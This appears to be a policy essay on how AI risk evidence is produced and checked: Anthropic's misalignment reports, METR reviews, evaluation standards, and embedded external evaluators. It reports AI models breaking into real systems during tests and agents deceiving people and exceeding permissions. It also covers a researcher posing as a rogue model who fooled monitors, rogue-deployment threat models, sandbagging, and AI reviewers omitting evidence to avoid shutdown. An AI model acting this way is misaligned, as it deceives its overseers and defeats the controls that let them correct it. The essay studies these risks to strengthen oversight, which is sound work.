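Claim 5, that safeguards would prevent most of the harm, relies heavily on monitoring. For reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many harmful attempts, that many of these would occur where the company is watching, and that the company would detect at least one and could then stop the problem.

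If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 attempts. Weak monitoring can therefore be enough against a model that keeps trying, but it offers little protection against one that needs to succeed only once. The attempts are also not independent if the model can work out where it is not monitored. thezvi also doubts that dangerous attempts would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

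Anthropic treats irreversible harms separately, because noticing them afterwards may not help. It argues that if a model copied its weights to outside computers or kept running secretly inside the company, people would probably limit the damage before it became catastrophic. thezvi finds this unconvincing and sees no reason to assume that Model 2's escape would turn out well. He also rejects Claim 6, because he thinks people are unlikely to respond effectively to pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection.

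Claim 7 is that the list of threats is sufficient, and his objection to it is more general. Anthropic prepared its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so success against those pathways is weak evidence of how it would cope with a threat it had not anticipated.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low". A separate change to its rating for known biological weapons followed the gap in its safeguards. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it kept the "low" rating for misalignment and attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

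Those disclosures included the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of test records that its search for such cases had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

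The break-ins are weak evidence of dangerous goals because the models had been told that the targets were simulated. They are more relevant to Claim 5, that Anthropic would notice. The company discovered the first three only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records, and thezvi asks whether it can be so sure of noticing next time. The tests show that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months, although Anthropic monitors ordinary internal use differently from these tests.

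Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and presented the higher rating of "low" as a precaution. thezvi thinks "low" is the lowest rating the company could have chosen, because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

### What METR found

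METR has reviewed several of these reports and has tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions more than with the reasoning behind them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and agrees with Anthropic about all nine pathways. METR fully agreed with only the first of the three general claims, which was that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks.

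METR's main doubt was about hidden reasoning. A model may need to write out its steps to plan a complicated act of sabotage, but not to have a simple thought such as "this is a test". METR therefore thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though it considered this unlikely. It also disputed Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would gain little by appearing less capable than it was. Such a model might do so to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

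METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found that several subclaims needed more analysis and experiments to be convincing. It worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour too. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

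In May 2026 METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low because the model could not easily do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its models had passed most of the tests meant to measure this ability.

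METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. The questions were also too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it replaced every researcher.

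METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

METR's two reviews of the August report drew on very different amounts of evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything. METR also saw extensive non-public data for the other review, in which it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

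### Argument or advocacy

Critics of safety cases object that the developer chooses the conclusion and then collects support for it. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

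An AI company has a financial interest in concluding that it can release its model. Anthropic's misalignment argument left thezvi slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed that these were the company's best. The other commentator welcomed the attempt to formalise the risk but found many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a company will reach its preferred conclusion with or without one, and that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack. METR could identify the survey as the weak point in the February report because Anthropic had shown how much depended on it. Reviews can also improve an argument before publication. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because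 Anthropic had addressed some of the others. Anthropic also rated the risk higher than it thought its own argument required, which is hard to explain as pure advocacy.

This reply is convincing about weak premises but less so about missing ones. A reviewer can easily attack a survey of 16 people, but nothing in the February report would have prompted a reviewer to ask about the contractor platforms where the biological filters were off. Reviewers can also accept a conclusion for reasons outside the argument. In both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, METR's confidence came partly from the model's uneventful public use, which Anthropic could not have cited when deciding whether to release it. The same kind of evidence misled the Nimrod team, even though it covered thirty years.

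Developers could reduce the bias by paying a second team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and publishing both cases. They could also follow METR's 2025 advice to specify which evidence is critical, so that readers know what would change the conclusion. For the ransomware model, the developer could announce before its trials that it will not open the public service if more than 69% of the teams playing criminal gangs get useful help.

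## How strong the evidence must be

Suppose the developer of the ransomware model holds its trial with ten teams playing criminal gangs, and five of them get useful help. Its safety case fails if more than 69% of real gangs would get such help. The trial's result of 50% is comfortably lower, but with only ten teams the true share could be anywhere between about 18% and 82%. Whether the developer can open the public service depends on three separate matters:

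- The quality of the evidence is how well it supports the claim. Ten teams are few, and they may not behave like real gangs.
- The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. If the developer had no strong view before the trial, it should now be about 90% sure that the share is below 69%. That is enough if the claim only has to be more likely than not, but too little if the standard is 95%.
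- The burden of proof falls on whoever loses if nobody can meet the standard. At 95%, a developer that has to prove the share is below 69% fails, so the service stays closed. A regulator that has to prove the share is above 69% fails too, so the service opens.

### What makes evidence good

Assessors can judge the quality of the trial by six tests:

- Validity: the trial measures what the claim is about. If the judges count any long answer from the model as "useful help", they are measuring how much it talks.
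- Reliability: repeated measurements agree. Two judges who watch the same team should reach the same verdict.
- Reproducibility: other researchers can repeat the trial from its description and get a similar result.
- Falsifiability: the developer has said in advance which result would prove it wrong, as it did by naming 69%.
- Completeness of reporting: readers can learn who the teams were, how long they had and which attempts the developer left out.
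- Relevance to real use, or external validity: the result carries over from professionals in a short exercise to gangs with months to spare.

Evidence can pass one test and fail another. Judges who all count long answers will agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

Governments have written the most detailed advice for automated tests, in which a computer grades the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Best Practice* (2026), it recommends that evaluators try out prompts and settings on one set of tasks, typically 70 to 80% of them, and report results only for tasks they have not looked at. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and reports the best score on the same tasks, that score is partly luck. For a release decision, this mistake is less dangerous than poor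 elicitation because it overstates the model's capabilities.

The network also advises evaluators to agree on their methods before collecting data and to record which company hosted the model, since the same model's abilities can differ materially from one host to another. But the guidance doesn't cover uplift trials, red-teaming, tests of tendencies or the interpretation of results, four things that decisions about severe risks depend on heavily.

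### Six aspects from 2024

The network's first attempt at common ground was broader. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named six aspects of a good risk assessment, which differ in how easily an outsider can check them:

| Aspect | What assessors should do | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Produce results that directly inform safeguards, for example by comparing the risk with a set tolerance | Yes, if the developer published the tolerance beforehand |
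| Transparent | Disclose methods and results as far as possible | Partly, since a reader may not notice a test that the developer never mentioned |
| Comprehensive | Use a variety of methods to cover a broad range of harms | Only in one direction: a missing harm proves a gap, but nothing proves that there are none |
| Multistakeholder | Involve people from many fields, including those whom the system may affect | Outsiders can check who took part, but hardly whether anyone listened |
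| Iterative | Repeat the assessment regularly and monitor the system after release | Yes, from the dates |
| Reproducible | Document the work so that others can repeat it, as far as possible | Yes, by repeating it, but only with access to the system |

The aspects that are easiest to check reveal the least about quality. A developer could announce a risk tolerance, consult many people and publish an assessment every month, and the assessments could still be poor. Reproducibility is the most useful of the six aspects because a second team that repeats the work tests the result itself. Under "comprehensive", the network also asks for estimates that are "evidence-based, falsifiable and balanced", which would be more useful as a separate requirement.

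None of the six aspects sets a standard of proof, and members of the network may apply them as they see fit. Governments do not always meet the transparency aspect themselves. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it.

### What a report has to disclose

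STREAM, short for a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, turns transparency into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version applies to tests of chemical and biological knowledge that use a fixed set of questions. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

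- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, and which scores would establish or rule out a worrying capability.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards switched on.
- Performance: average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
- Baseline: how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
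- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

The last group also includes how long staff had to interpret the results before release. A developer that allowed two days may have had little chance to act on a bad result.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such details matter. To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and was meant to make it more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but without a description of the change, readers could have compared o3's score with results from the easier version.

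STREAM rates how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for describing a multiple-choice exam that has little to do with making a weapon. The checklist would still help, because a critic could see the problem from the sample question in the report.

Full disclosure can also damage the evidence. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, and some questions would help an attacker. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore recommends keeping a large proportion of a test set private. Under STREAM, developers can show sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many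 details with national AI institutes, but a wider range of experts could suggest improvements if developers published more. The Canadian department also wants evaluators to disclose any conflict of interest, a requirement that is not among STREAM's 28 criteria.

### Standards that are still in draft

Official guidance on the kinds of evidence that matter most for severe risks is only now appearing. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft on automated tests, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In November it released a draft on uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means superintelligence. The public can comment on the uplift draft until 22 February. Until NIST finishes it, researchers planning uplift trials can use RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model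 evaluations*, which draws on practice in fields such as psychology and economics.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published standards for managing AI risk, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them were written for narrow AI. The paper sorts the open problems by cause: scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies do not apply what everyone accepts. A regulator can address the last kind by enforcing existing standards, but it cannot write a good standard for something on which scientists have no settled view.

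Britain's AISI acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices used to manage their risks. It hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### Grading a finding as doctors would

Medicine has a method for the next step, deciding how much confidence a set of results deserves. Under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization uses for its guidelines, reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for a claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies usually at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem:

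- Bias: flaws in a study's design or conduct pushed the result in one direction.
- Inconsistency: similar studies found different things.
- Indirectness: the people, treatment or outcome in the study differ from those in the claim.
- Imprecision: the range of plausible results is too wide.

They also lower it if researchers have probably left studies with unwelcome results unpublished, and can raise it if, for example, an observational study finds a very large effect.

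The Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI, makes a good exercise. It was randomized, so it starts at high. Bias looks minor, since the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. No other large laboratory trial exists with which it could be inconsistent. The remaining two problems depend on the claim:

| Claim | Imprecision | Indirectness | Certainty |
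|---|---|---|---|
| The models of mid-2025 did not double novices' success at the trial's tasks | −2, because the range of 0.24 to 2.62 includes a doubling | 0 | Low |
| Today's models would not double a real attacker's success | −2, for the same reason | −1, because the models and the people differ | Very low |
| The models of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed | −1, because only nine people finished | 0 | Moderate |

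Another reviewer might lower a rating by one level instead of the two shown in this table. GRADE still relies on such judgements, but it requires reviewers to state them. The exercise also shows how a developer and its critics can cite the same trial for opposite purposes without either misreporting it, because one side relies on the third claim while the other disputes the second.

GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, fits some AI evidence badly. Doctors mostly want to know the average effect of a treatment, while an AI assessor may only want to know whether a model can do something at all. One recorded case of a model breaking into a realistic network is nearly enough to show that it can, although the case has no control group and would start with a low rating under GRADE.

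GRADE's most useful lesson for AI is that the certainty of the evidence is separate from the strength of a recommendation. Guideline writers normally avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low, but they make exceptions, including some where one option could be catastrophic.

### When a 0.2% chance is enough

The cost of being wrong explains those exceptions. Suppose a developer can delay a release for six months to improve its safeguards. The delay would cost $2 billion, and the harm it might avert would cost $1 trillion. Delay pays if:

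Reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the delay

The break-even point is $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 0.2%. A decision-maker facing these costs should act on any probability above 0.2%, even though a scientist would call a hypothesis with a 0.2% chance of being true almost certainly false.

The 0.2% is the amount by which the delay reduces the risk, not the whole risk. If the chance of harm is 1% and better safeguards would halve it, the delay is worth $5 billion and the developer should wait. If the chance is 0.3% and the safeguards would halve it, the delay is worth only $1.5 billion, too little to justify waiting. A delay may not reduce the risk at all if nobody improves anything in that time, or if a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

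When the stakes are smaller, the same formula can require strong evidence. If the developer's risk model is right, offering the ransomware model as a public service would add $7.2 million of damage a year. Suppose that keeping it closed for a year would cost honest users $6 million in lost security work, and that the service would add no damage if the risk model is wrong. The developer should then be more than 83% sure that the risk model is right before withholding the service.

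Critics can object that anyone can lower the standard by imagining a larger disaster. If the harm is $100 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.002%, and hardly any evidence could show that a risk is smaller than that. This justifies requiring some support for the probability as well as the damage, such as a described pathway and a test showing that the model can complete part of it, but it does not justify demanding near-certainty. Even under a low standard, experts who accepted both costs would disagree about whether to delay if they disagreed as widely about how much risk a delay would remove as they do about the risk of a major outbreak.

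The decision also determines what kind of claim the evidence must support. A developer with a risk limit needs an upper bound, because a best estimate just below the limit is about as likely to be too low as too high. To choose between safeguards, it needs only a rough ranking. Suppose account checks stop eight of ten teams and refusals stop two of ten others. The trial is large enough to favour the account checks, although they might stop only about half of all such teams. That uncertainty hardly matters to a manager deciding which safeguard to improve, but the service could exceed its risk limit if the lower figure is correct.

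### Waiting for better evidence

Politicians and researchers who want AI policy to be "evidence-based" disagree about what to do while the evidence is poor. Those who would wait argue that early rules tend to address the wrong problem and are hard to repeal. They can point to the Active Site trial, in which AI helped novices much less than forecasters had predicted. A law based on the forecasts would have assumed an effect that the trial did not find. Restrictions also cause harm, for example to a dental practice whose IT contractor could not use a model to find a flaw in time.

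Those who favor acting sooner argue that waiting for stronger evidence can do more harm than acting early. For example, AI matched top virologists on a test of laboratory problems years before most forecasters expected. A government that waited for that result before drafting a law would have started after AI already had the capability.

They also point out that developers control most of the data. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The public learned from Anthropic itself that its biological filters had been off on its contractor platforms. If regulators can act only on proof, and companies decide how much evidence regulators see, a company can avoid regulation by not looking for problems. McCaslin and colleagues list industries, including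 tobacco and asbestos, in which companies hid or distorted evidence of harm. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

These precedents show what companies can do when evidence threatens their profits, but not that AI companies are doing it, and several AI companies publish findings that embarrass them. The precedents are still a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, which can run the trials and read the logs. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. Anthropic recommends something similar for AI, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It also urges countries to harmonize their standards of evidence, so that developers cannot benefit from the weakest.

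Placing the burden of proof on developers can become a ban if the standard is too high, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never cause serious harm. It would be fair to have developers make the case for safety, with a standard that rises with the stakes. Measures that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports, need little proof to justify them. They cost less than a halt in development, governments can repeal them, and they also serve people who would rather wait for better data. A long pause is harder to justify on weak evidence, and its supporters and opponents will probably continue to disagree because they differ about the size of the harm as well as the facts.

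### When AI systems produce the evidence

AI systems increasingly help produce the evidence about AI systems by grading tests, playing the role of experts and searching logs for misbehaviour. Anthropic expects that they may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be skilled at deception. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" at that stage, and a careful check of whether AI systems could have manipulated the key evidence.

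A misaligned AI reviewer might be accurate about thousands of trivial records and omit the one that would lead its developer to shut it down, whereas an ordinary faulty instrument makes mistakes regardless of their consequences. Even without deception, a model will neither avoid nor report a kind of misbehaviour that it does not recognize as wrong.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare AI graders' verdicts with people's on a representative sample. This comparison catches common mistakes but not rare ones. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million of its records in a search for break-ins. If staff had reread 300 of those records and found no errors, Claude could still have been wrong about 1%, or 92,000 records. Assessors can learn more by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the records and counting how many the AI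 reviewer reports, as long as it cannot tell which ones they planted. They can also use a second reviewer from another company and store the original records where no AI system can alter them.

Staff can check some AI-produced evidence directly. If an AI system writes a program that breaks into a test network, they can run the program, and it makes little difference who wrote it. But if an AI system searches a million records and finds nothing, the result is only as reliable as the search. A developer can therefore treat an AI reviewer's report of a problem much like a human reviewer's, but should get independent confirmation before relying on a finding of no problems.

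## Who checks the evidence and what the law requires

The developer of the ransomware model hired the ten teams that played criminal gangs, set their time limit and decided what counted as useful help. It also makes money if the answer comes out below 69%. An outsider could repeat the trial, but how much the second result reassures anyone depends on how independent the outsider is. Independence has five parts:

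- Money: the evaluator's income does not depend on what it finds.
- Choice of questions: the evaluator decides what to test. A developer that is proud of its refusals might invite tests of those and none of how well it guards the weights.
- Access: the evaluator can reach the systems, records and people that it needs.
- Control over publication: the evaluator decides what the public reads, and when.
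- Freedom to disagree: the evaluator can criticise the developer without facing a lawsuit or losing access to the next model.

An evaluator can have some of these without the others. The table compares self-assessment with two outside arrangements at OpenAI. In the first, METR (2026) tested the GPT-5.6 Sol model before its release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. The second is a six-week pilot inside the company. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce set out the pilot's terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

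| | Self-assessment | METR's test before release | Transluce's pilot inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer pays the assessors | METR takes no payment, only access and free use of models | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Choice of questions | The developer's | METR used its own software tasks | OpenAI's tests of model alignment, with some of Transluce's own tools |
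| Access | Potentially everything | The final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the models' raw reasoning, all through an online interface | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | The developer decides | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions |
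| Disagreement | Staff depend on the company for their jobs | Criticism needed the same approval | Transluce can say if restrictions affected its conclusions, and can complain to a board committee |

A company's power to approve outside evaluators' reports can mislead the public even if the company seldom blocks one. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in four models out of ten, and developers allow every clean report but block half of the others. The public sees six clean reports and two that describe serious problems, and concludes that one model in four has a serious problem. Redacting part of a report does less damage, if readers can see that something is missing.

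Testing only the finished model can also miss earlier incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. An outside test of the ransomware model before release may show how well its refusals work for customers, but not whether the model could already reach the internet from the developer's own network.

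### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a broader approach in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. It assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March, rather than a single model about to be released. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models.

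METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It reached three conclusions:

- The agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
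- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of what agents did for them. Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategy and anticipating an opponent. For evidence on motive, METR relied mostly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial tests of tendencies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

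To test the safeguards, one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost at once. Current models have to do that kind of thinking in writing, so monitors that read it could catch a similar plan. This reassuring conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, an assumption that also supports much of Anthropic's case on misalignment.

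METR could make these statements about four companies at once because no single developer had chosen the question. It still relied on the companies for claims it could not check, such as that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look readable. The attack on Hugging Face, two months after the report appeared, fits the first conclusion better than any claim that such behaviour was far off, although it was not a rogue deployment.

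### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

The three-week assessment at Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, according to the GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors have long worked this way.

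The second took place at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site, and they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of both companies promised something more lasting. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should see the material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the team's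 six members, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks more like contract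 work than assessment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says it does not have it. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on each request for more material, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that outsiders find their blind spots by talking to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

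Her point about blind spots is persuasive because nobody was looking for the worst recent failures. An evaluator testing Anthropic's biological filters at the company's request might have found them excellent without ever learning that they were switched off on contractor platforms. Talking to an engineer who worked on those platforms could have been more useful than asking another thousand test questions.

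### Redaction and delay

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

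That reason is respectable, since a published recipe for faster AI research could itself increase the risk. But readers can't reproduce the result from the published account, so they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. The report is still valuable because METR could say how much was missing and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. NPR links the report to new calls for regulation of AI systems that build more powerful ones.

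OpenAI's terms vary between groups. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings on those models will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which supervises the company, but they need not go to a regulator.

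Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. If a report describes a working way around a filter, a few weeks' delay protects the public. A report on whether a model deceives its developers contains little that an attacker could use, so the case for waiting is weaker. Long delays also make findings outdated, because models improve quickly.

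### What independent evaluators ask for

On 18 September, before either company had settled its terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a letter setting out five minimum conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

- independence, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements
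- openness about methods, access and terms, with a time-limited redaction process that protects only interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
- access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's programme does well on the second condition because it includes four groups, but it does poorly on the last. OpenAI's right to redact "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is wider than the Forum would allow, since nearly everything inside a company is non-public. Anthropic gives METR access closer to what the Forum wants, but most of that access goes to METR alone, and few people outside can tell whether METR has missed something.

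Beyond access, Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents. They also recommend that developers give the evaluator reasons for refusing any request for information, make a named senior employee answerable for the findings, and publish which recommendations they will adopt and by when. By comparison, the six-week assessment at OpenAI was only a trial. Transluce hopes to follow it with a fuller assessment early in 2027, but the details are not settled.

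Many of the Forum's signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they have an interest in expanding it. Their conditions may still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask what embedded evaluators produce as well as what they can access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. An evaluator who watches a demonstration in the ransomware developer's office has excellent access, but she has evidence only when she has run the trial with teams she recruited, or drawn her own sample of the account records and counted how many attacks the filters missed. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

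### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An accurate finding reduces risk only if somebody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers classed 211 of these findings as unfavourable results that could indicate a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of those met set criteria for significant risk.

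The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a step, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly connected it with the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

The share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no response. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair, so the next evaluator does not know whether to test the flaw again. The public follow-up report that Charnock and colleagues recommend would resolve this with little effort. Stephen Casper contributed to both papers, so their agreement about the remedy is not independent support for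 it.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

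Companies that sign the Code of Practice must model each systemic risk using methods that are at least "state of the art", but the Code does not say which methods qualify. A company could offer a Bayesian network, a panel of experts or a few pages of scenarios, and nobody has yet settled which of these meet the standard. The Code also leaves each company to define its own limit on acceptable risk.

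The Code is firmer about outside scrutiny. An appendix quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early for an evaluator and cannot find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The appendix covers tests of the model, so a signatory could meet it without letting outsiders inspect its internal monitoring.

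California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a European maximum of $600 million, or 3%.

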